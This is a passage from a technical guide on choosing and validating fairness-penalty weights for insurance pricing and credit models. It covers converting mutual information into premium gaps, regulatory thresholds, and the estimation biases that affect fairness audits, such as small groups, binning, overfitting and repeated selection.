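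2. Fit the outcome by least squares, using both the sensitive attributes and the residuals as inputs.
3. Calculate the share of the variance in predictions due to the sensitive attributes. If it is no more than the permitted share r, stop.
4. Otherwise, add a ridge penalty (a penalty on squared coefficients) to the coefficients of the sensitive attributes only, and increase it until the share equals r.

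The share falls steadily as the penalty grows, so only one penalty gives the permitted share, and a simple search finds it. The other coefficients do not change.

In the worked model, the share is b²/(1 + b²), which is 20% for ordinary least squares. If the insurer permits a 5% share, b has to be 0.229. Minimising (0.5 − b)² + kb² gives b = 0.5/(1 + k), so the ridge weight k is 1.18. With this weight, the gap in average premiums is £46. The analyst needs cross-validation only to check the error and the share on new drivers.

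Across 50 runs of ten-fold cross-validation, the share on held-out data matched the one requested. Scutari and colleagues also compared their method with their own implementation of Steinberg's information penalty on three datasets. They could not make the information penalty hit a chosen share exactly, because the relationship between γ and the share is highly nonlinear. Their method had the lower prediction error whenever the permitted share was below 10%. This comparison favours their method somewhat, since they judged fairness by the measure it controls rather than by mutual information.

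The method is simple, but it may not make predictions fully independent of group. Setting the share to zero equalises the groups' average predictions, but their spreads can still differ. The method also needs each person's group at prediction time, even when r is zero, because the residuals depend on it. This rules it out for gender in European insurance pricing.

The same penalty does not enforce separation in general, although Scutari and colleagues suggest that it can. They reason that removing the effect of the sensitive attributes would make predictions independent of them given the outcome. But in the worked model, b = 0 removes the group's effect entirely and still leaves a separation violation of 0.077 nats.

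Starting from the limit, as they do, is still useful with an information penalty. Since the violation normally falls as γ rises, an analyst can search for the γ that just meets a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 nats in the worked model, γ = 0.5 is too small and γ = 2 is larger than necessary. Trying γ = 1 gives 0.056 nats, which is too high, and γ = 1.2 gives 0.049, which just meets the tolerance.

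### Turning nats into group gaps

Few regulators or customers can judge whether 0.05 nats is acceptable. For independence, a rough conversion is possible when there are two groups whose predictions follow bell curves with the same spread. If one group makes up a share p of the population and the gap is not too large,

gap in averages ≈ standard deviation within groups × √[ 2I / (p(1 − p)) ],

where I is the information in nats. The table applies this to the worked model, where the standard deviation within groups is £100, and assumes an average premium of £600. The last column shows how often someone who saw only a driver's premium could guess the driver's group correctly, where 50% is chance.

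| γ | Information, in nats | Gap in average premiums | How much more the costlier group pays | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | £100 | 18% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | £80 | 14% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.031 | £50 | 9% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.005 | £20 | 3% | 54% |

Information scales with the square of the gap, so a percentage reduction in nats overstates how much the gap has shrunk. Raising γ from 0 to 2 removes 75% of the information but only half the gap. An insurer that advertised this as a 75% reduction in unfairness would mislead its customers.

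The gap that a tolerance permits also depends on the sizes of the groups. A tolerance of 0.05 nats permits a gap of about £63 when the groups are equal in size, but about £105 when one group makes up 10% of drivers. If that group makes up 1%, the total uncertainty about group membership is 0.056 nats, so a model could meet the tolerance while its premiums almost identified the group. A fixed tolerance in nats therefore protects small minorities least. The normalised measure, which divides by H(A), helps, but a limit on the gap itself is clearer.

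The conversion is approximate on real data. When groups differ slightly, and only in their averages, the information should be about half the "between" share in Lee and colleagues' results. For the combined version on the reoffending data at a weight of 10, this gives 0.11 nats, but the measured figure was 0.050. The formula is therefore useful for choosing a starting tolerance, after which the analyst should calculate the actual gaps from the held-out predictions. Groups with similar averages can still differ in spread, so a few other points in each group's distribution are worth reporting, such as the premium that the most expensive tenth exceeds.

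If the goal is separation, the relevant gap is between drivers with the same claims. In the worked model with no penalty, drivers in the costlier group pay £43 more than drivers in the other group who turn out to have the same claims, which is less than half the £100 overall gap. The £43 gap is the figure to give a regulator who accepts differences based on claims.

A gap between groups also matters more in some parts of the scale than in others. When an organisation uses a classifier to rank people for loans, marketing offers or fraud checks, it acts only on scores above a cut-off, which changes with its budget. In *Decision-Centric Fairness*, De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025) therefore penalise group differences only in the range where the cut-off might fall. They argue that equalising the other scores can reduce accuracy without changing any decision. A tolerance for this kind of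 classifier could apply only to that range. But every insurance premium affects somebody, so a tolerance for premiums should cover the whole scale.

### Do current rules set a number?

The best-known threshold is the American four-fifths rule for hiring, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. It concerns yes-or-no decisions, and Boonen and colleagues note that its application to insurance pricing is disputed. If a regulator applied it to average premiums, every model in the table above would pass, including the one with no penalty, because £550 is 85% of £650. The 5% threshold in Colorado's 2023 draft for life insurers would be much stricter. Only the model with γ = 8 would stay below it, though exceeding it would trigger an investigation rather than a ban.

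Some rules restrict prices directly. The US Affordable Care Act lets health insurers charge older adults at most three times what they charge younger ones. Under pure community rating, as Boonen and colleagues describe it, insurers must charge everyone the same for the same cover, whatever their age or health. The European Union forbids insurers to use gender in setting premiums. These rules govern how an insurer may use a characteristic, but do not limit the gap that remains when other inputs, such as postcode, stand in for it.

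The European Union's pay-transparency directive requires an employer to assess pay jointly with workers' representatives when average pay for women and men in the same category differs by at least 5% and the employer can neither justify nor correct the difference. This is a useful model for prices because the threshold is in familiar units and the employer has a chance to explain the difference. None of these rules sets a limit in nats or on the whole distribution of predictions. De Vos and colleagues likewise find that EU law does not require equality across all of a model's possible outputs. An analyst therefore cannot look up a legal value for the tolerance.

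### Who should set the tolerance

Lee and colleagues leave the choice of weight to the modeller, guided by ethical standards and regulation. Boonen and colleagues see their criterion weights as a way for regulators, insurers and actuaries to state their priorities, but the researchers set the weights themselves in the experiment. Leaving the choice to the modeller is unavoidable in research but a poor arrangement for a model in use. The modeller works for the insurer, which loses money when predictions are wrong, whereas unfair prices harm the customers.

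The choice of weight also moves money between customers. In the worked model, increasing γ from 0 to 2 lowers the average premium by £25 in one group and raises it by £25 in the other. On Boonen and colleagues' larger dataset, several of the fairness methods produced premiums above expected claims for young women and below expected claims for young men. Both groups have a reasonable claim to be heard, but the analyst picks the weight without them.

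Competition is another reason for a common limit, because an insurer that narrows the gap alone has to charge low-risk customers more than its rivals do and may lose them. This pressure is much weaker if every insurer faces the same limit. The main argument against a regulator's limit is that the same gap may be easy for one insurer to close and hard for another, and a regulator may not know what is achievable. Robertson and colleagues raised a similar objection to setting limits before the trade-off has been explored.

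Both concerns can be met if the regulator sees the curves before setting the limit. Insurers would all use the same measures to report the error and the group gaps at each fairness weight. The regulator would hear from customers in the affected groups, decide whether claims costs can justify a difference, and set the largest acceptable gap in pounds or per cent. Each insurer's analysts would then find the smallest γ that meets that limit. Where no regulator is involved, a committee outside the modelling team could do the same job, provided it records its reasons and sets the limit before the analysts choose the final model.

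## Sampling error, overfitting and other ways the choice goes wrong

Any rule for choosing the fairness weight relies on estimates that can be wrong. These errors can make a model look more or less fair than it is, and each kind of error needs a different remedy.

### Small groups

In the earlier example with 50 minority drivers among 1,000, a fold of 200 holds about ten of them. Suppose premiums have a standard deviation of £100 within each group, and minority drivers really pay £50 more on average. The gap measured in one fold has a standard error of £32, nearly all of it because the fold has only ten minority drivers, so the measured gap could be £110, or £10 in the other direction. Pooling the held-out predictions from all five folds cuts the standard error to about £15.

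Sampling error can make the estimated gap too large or too small, but it makes the estimated information too high on average. Information grows with the square of the gap, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Here the true information is about 0.006 nats, but applying the conversion formula to each fold's gap gives an average of 0.0084 nats, which is 42% too high.

Separation makes the shortage worse because it compares people within each outcome level. With four bands of claims cost, the ten minority drivers become two or three per band. The occupation classification task in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* had 2,576 people spread over 180 combinations of occupation and race, an average of about 14 per combination and fewer than three in a held-out fifth of the data. Training on batches of 512 people still produced the same general trade-off as larger batches, though less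 smoothly. But a penalty can reduce a violation even when the estimate of that violation is too inaccurate to compare with a tolerance.

Analysts should therefore state how many minority members each estimate is based on. If there are too few, they can pool folds, add data from earlier years or use wider outcome bands.

### Upward bias from counting

The simplest way to estimate a separation violation is to sort outcomes and predictions into bins and count. Even when there is no violation, the two groups' counts differ by chance. Each difference adds to the estimate and none subtracts from it, because information is never negative. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* gives the leading term of this bias for n people:

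bias ≈ K_Y (K_S − 1)(K_A − 1) / (2n),

where K_Y, K_S and K_A are the numbers of outcome bins, prediction bins and groups. With ten outcome bins, ten prediction bins, two groups and 400 people, the bias is 10 × 9 × 1 / 800 = 0.11 nats. The worked model with no fairness penalty has a true separation violation of only 0.045 nats, so a perfectly fair model could look more than twice as unfair as that one. With 4,000 people the bias falls to 0.011.

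The formula assumes large samples, but in this example each combination of bins and group holds two people on average. If the bins are equally full, the bias is nearer 0.14 nats. Fewer bins reduce the bias, to about 0.025 nats with five of each, but hide real differences within a bin.

A permutation baseline measures the bias without a formula. The analyst shuffles the group labels at random, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this a few hundred times. Shuffling destroys any real link between prediction and group, so the average of the shuffled estimates is the amount that chance alone produces. For separation, the analyst must shuffle the labels within each outcome bin, because shuffling everyone together would also destroy the link between group and outcome. If the real estimate is 0.18 nats and the shuffled ones average 0.14, the corrected figure is 0.04. If the real estimate lies well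 inside the range of the shuffled ones, the analyst cannot distinguish the violation from zero.

The choice of bins also affects comparisons between fairness weights. With bins of a fixed width, such as £50, a model with a narrower range of premiums fills fewer bins. Its estimated violation then falls, even if its premiums reveal just as much about the protected attribute. Setting the bins at percentiles of each model's predictions avoids this.

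### Negative estimates

Testing a classifier on held-out people can instead make the estimate too low. The classifier learns some noise from its training data, which makes its guesses about new people slightly worse. If the prediction contains no information about the group, the classifier does worse than guessing from the group shares alone, and the estimate is negative. For a logistic regression, the shortfall is roughly the number of features divided by twice the number of training cases, so 20 features and 200 cases give an estimate of about −0.05 nats. Steinberg and colleagues got slightly negative scores in their control run, and these disappeared when they scored the classifiers on the training data, which biases the estimate upward.

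Analysts should keep negative values when they average over folds. Replacing them with zero brings back an upward bias, because it removes the errors that are too low but keeps those that are too high.

### Choosing the audit classifier

Steinberg and colleagues note that when an audit classifier does no better than chance, cross-validation cannot easily show whether the model is fair or the classifier is too weak. The analyst can test the classifier by planting a violation of known size. To do this, the analyst shuffles the group labels, so that no real violation remains, then adds £50 to every premium in one of the shuffled groups. If premiums have a standard deviation of £100 and the groups are equal in size, the correct estimate is about 0.03 nats. A classifier that finds much less is too weak or has too little data. To test whether the classifier can detect a difference in spread, the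 analyst can instead stretch one shuffled group's premiums around their average.

The audit classifier should differ from the training classifier, which would miss the same dependence in the audit as it did in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use separate classifiers in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, where they learn a compressed version of people's data for later classification tasks. During the search for this version, a classifier that predicts people's group gets one to ten training steps per candidate, which is fast but leaves it imperfect. After choosing a candidate, they train a separate classifier to predict the group from it and test the result on data not used in the search.

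The audit classifier should also be more flexible, but in small samples a classifier with many features fits more noise. The analyst can try several classifiers and keep the one that assigns the highest average log-probability to the true groups of held-out people. The classifiers must output probabilities, so the analyst should train them with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as log loss.

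The audit should use the model's raw output. In the celebrity-photograph experiments in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, several methods looked much fairer after a cut-off turned their probabilities into yes-or-no answers, although the probabilities still depended on the group. An insurer that audits price bands but charges exact premiums could likewise miss that the premiums depend on the group.

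### Fairness overfitting

A model can satisfy a fairness penalty on its training data and still be unfair to new people. Suppose the insurer in the worked model trains on 300 drivers, 150 in each group, and makes the gap in average premiums exactly zero. By chance, the average of U (the part of the cost that mileage and similar inputs predict) differs between the two groups, typically by about £12. The fitted group coefficient cancels this difference in the sample, but new drivers do not share the difference, so the model leaves a gap of about £12 in their average premiums. If one group had only 30 of the 300 drivers, the typical gap would be £19.

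More flexible models have more ways to fit such accidents. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in neural-network classifiers that predicted reoffending or income, with gender or race as the sensitive attribute. They defined fairness overfitting as the fairness violation on the test data minus the violation on the training data. For each training size, they drew 21 samples of twice that size and split each one at random into training and test halves 50 times, so each point on their graphs is based on 1,050 runs.

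On the reoffending data, every method overfitted, including ordinary training with no penalty, most of all when data was scarce. Some fairness penalties slightly reduced the gap between training and held-out results, but others increased it, sometimes to twice that of ordinary training. A low fairness violation during training is therefore weak evidence that the model will be fair on new data, and the analyst has to judge each penalty weight on held-out data.

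Laakom and colleagues also proved upper limits on this overfitting. For independence, the limit is proportional to a term that depends mainly on the smaller group:

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2),

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. With 100 people in each group the term is 0.020. With 190 and 10 it is 0.089, more than four times as large for the same total. For separation, the limit depends on the smallest combination of outcome and group.

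Because of this result, they drew half of every training batch from each group. The table shows the gap between men and women in average predicted probability of reoffending on test data.

| Penalty | 250 cases: ordinary batches | 250 cases: balanced | 2,500 cases: ordinary batches | 2,500 cases: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in averages | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Hilbert–Schmidt (kernel) | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
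| Kamishima's mutual information | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing the batches helped in every row, but overfitting cannot fully explain the improvement. Overfitting should have shrunk with ten times as much data, yet with ordinary batches the kernel penalty left almost the same gap. Part of the gain probably comes from a stronger penalty. The kernel measure is smaller when one group is rare, so balancing the groups raises the penalty's effective weight, and an analyst might get a similar result by raising γ. The mutual-information penalty gained little from balancing here, but on the income data with 20,000 cases, balancing cut the gap it left between men and women from 0.026 to 0.007.

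An insurer that balances whole batches also gives the smaller group's errors more weight in the fitting loss than its share of customers warrants. Balancing only the data used for the fairness penalty avoids this. Overfitting should be slight for a linear regression with few inputs and thousands of drivers in each group, but hundreds of postcode columns would make it a bigger concern.

### Picking the best of many weights

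Held-out results are no longer a fair test of a model once the analyst has used them to choose it. Suppose 12 models have the same true violation, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.008 nats. The lowest estimate will be about 0.013 nats below the true value on average. This bias is usually smaller when the models come from neighbouring fairness weights, because the models are similar and the analyst tests them on the same folds, so their errors are correlated. It grows when the search covers many different settings.

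In experiments by Luo and colleagues, four of the six competing methods could meet the fairness limit on validation data but still often exceeded it on test data for the same task. The researchers cite repeated use of the same data as one reason to distrust such estimates. To avoid the problem, they created extra datasets only for tuning, then kept the chosen settings fixed when training on other datasets of the same size. As a safety margin, their search also doubles the upper confidence limit on the amount by which a candidate exceeds the permitted gap, and accepts the candidate only if that limit is no more than zero.

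If the chosen model fails the final test, their program reports that it has found no solution. It does not test a second candidate, because with enough attempts an unfair model would pass by luck. The same applies to an insurer with one test set, for whom a failure is a reason to collect new data rather than try the next weight on the same drivers.

Luo and colleagues ran each method 20 times, with a target of staying within the limit in at least 90% of runs. Their method met the target on all three datasets, but 20 runs are a rough check. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would still fail at most twice, and so meet the target, in about a fifth of such experiments.

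Nested cross-validation gives an honest estimate when the data are too few to spare a test set:

1. Split the data into five outer folds.
2. Set one aside. On the other four, run the whole selection procedure, including its own inner cross-validation and the rule for choosing a weight.
3. Train a model with the chosen weights on those four folds and measure its error and violation on the fold set aside.
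4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the results.

No outer fold influences the choice of γ that it tests. Each outer fold may lead to a different γ, so the average describes the procedure as a whole. Large differences between the five choices suggest that the data do not determine the weight well. The computation is manageable for a linear model. The compromise search grows from 215 regressions to 1,080, and one more search on all the data produces the final model.

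A simpler safeguard works if the analyst fixes the grid of weights in advance. With 12 weights, computing a 99.6% confidence interval for the violation at each weight ensures that all 12 intervals are correct at least 95% of the time. This correction does not cover weights that the analyst adds after seeing the results, such as those from a search for the γ that just meets a tolerance.

### Uncertainty in the trade-off curve

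The trade-off curve is an estimate, and a different sample would give a different curve. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, show this with a classifier that predicts reoffending. They tested the same model on two random samples of held-out people. At accuracies between 62% and 66%, the fairness violation was clearly higher on one curve than on the other.

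Their method produces the curve with confidence intervals. They train one neural network that takes the fairness weight as an extra input, and they draw that weight at random during training. Afterwards, entering any weight gives a model for that point on the curve. Training took about 105 minutes, while the usual approach needs 40 models that take roughly 100 minutes each.

Taufiq and colleagues compute the intervals from a separate calibration set, which was 10% of the data in their main experiments. For the upper end, they take a low estimate of the model's accuracy and a high estimate of its violation. Since this model exists, the smallest violation attainable at that accuracy cannot be higher than the model's own, however badly the network was trained. The lower end is harder to set because a better model might exist that nobody has found. They train two ordinary models at random penalty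 weights and lower the limit if either beats the curve, which happened for two of 12 curves. This check is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the lower limit is correct.

The intervals made it possible to distinguish bad luck from poor methods. Across all datasets and fairness measures, 45% of the results from adversarial training lay above the upper limit, compared with 2% for separately trained models with a simple penalty. Small datasets leave little data for calibration, however, so the intervals may be too wide to help.

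Their experiments cover only yes-or-no predictions, and some of their intervals assume a limit on each person's error, which squared error doesn't have. For a regression, the analyst can resample the held-out people many times and recompute the whole curve each time. The uncertainty in the violation can also be approximated without resampling. The classifier's estimate of I(S;A) is an average over held-out people, and when the violation is small, its standard error is about √(2I/n). At 0.05 nats and 1,000 people this is 0.01, so violations of 0.04 and 0.06 are hard to tell apart. Halving the standard error requires four times as many people.

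Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study the same problem for linear regression. They define fairness as equal squared error in two groups, not as low mutual information, so their formulas do not carry over directly. They prove a limit on how far the estimated models can fall from their targets along the whole frontier at once. This limit shrinks with the inverse square root of each group's size, so a large majority group cannot make up for a small minority group.

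They also found that estimating from limited data affects the groups unevenly. It may barely change the overall error while raising one group's error and lowering the other's, so the analyst gets a different trade-off from the one chosen. They recommend collecting similar numbers of samples from each group when the groups differ greatly in how inputs relate to outcomes and the analyst does not already know how the inputs are distributed.

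Allowing for uncertainty can reverse a decision. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the predictive gain from a mortgage variable with the loss of fairness it causes. With cautious estimates at the 99% confidence level, the ratio of gain to loss fell below 1, so the data no longer supported the claim that the gain was larger.

### Weights that are too large

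At very large weights, the fitting loss has little influence, and small random differences in training can determine the result. In the income experiments of *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, one adversarial method met a strict separation limit with an average accuracy of 55%, but the standard deviation across five folds was 28 percentage points. The paper's direct penalty met the same limit with 68% accuracy and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On other datasets, increasing the weight sometimes made the violation worse for some methods.

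Small reversals on held-out data may only be noise, which the standard errors can show. Larger ones usually mean that the optimiser stopped at a poor solution. This can often be fixed by training from several starting points, including the solution for the previous weight, and keeping the result with the lowest objective.

Near-constant predictions are easy to miss because they can still score reasonably well on the usual measures. Another method in the same experiment had the highest accuracy within the limit, 73%. But its AUC, the probability of ranking a person with a high income above one with a low income, was at most 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. About three quarters of the people in these records have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about as accurate. In a regression, the warning signs are an R² near zero and predictions with a much smaller standard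 deviation than those of the unpenalised model.

Some classifiers have a largest useful weight. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, study the best possible yes-or-no classifier for two groups, which applies a different cut-off to each group's probabilities. As the weight grows, the cut-offs move apart until the classifier accepts everyone in one group or nobody in the other. They prove that when the fairness goal is equal acceptance rates, the weight never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population, so with groups of 90% and 10%, the search can stop at 0.9.

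Mutual information in regression has no such limit, since the worked model reaches exact independence only as γ tends to infinity. The permutation baseline can serve as a practical limit, because once the estimated violation is no higher than is typical for shuffled data, a larger weight worsens the fit further with no benefit detectable in the data.

### When the population changes

Every estimate so far assumes that future customers resemble past ones. Random folds cannot test this because they mix all periods. Holding out the most recent year as the test set is a better check.

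Luo and colleagues point out that their guarantee about independence still holds if outcomes change, because it does not depend on them. It does not cover changes in people's characteristics or in the make-up of the groups. Separation, by contrast, can fail when outcomes change. In the worked model, it holds at b = 0.286 when the costlier group's claims are £100 higher on average. If that difference later falls to £40 and the insurer keeps the old model, drivers in that group pay £34 more than other drivers with the same claims, while the independence violation stays the same.

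An analyst who monitors the violation only in nats can mistake a change in group sizes for a change in fairness. In the worked model at γ = 2, if one group shrinks from half the customers to a tenth, the violation falls from 0.031 to 0.011 nats although no one's premium changes. Monitoring should therefore also track the gap in pounds.

The model can also affect which data are recorded. An insurer sees claims only from people who accept its price, and a lender sees repayments only from people it has lent to. New records then underrepresent people who declined the price or were refused a loan, and a separation estimate based on those records may be too high or too low. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, 2026) provides tests and a confidence set for the frontier in this situation. These methods require that the recorded characteristics account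 for who was selected, and that people of every kind had some chance of selection. A lender that rejects every applicant below a fixed score fails the second condition. It could meet that condition by approving a small random share of those applicants, though some of the loans would go bad.
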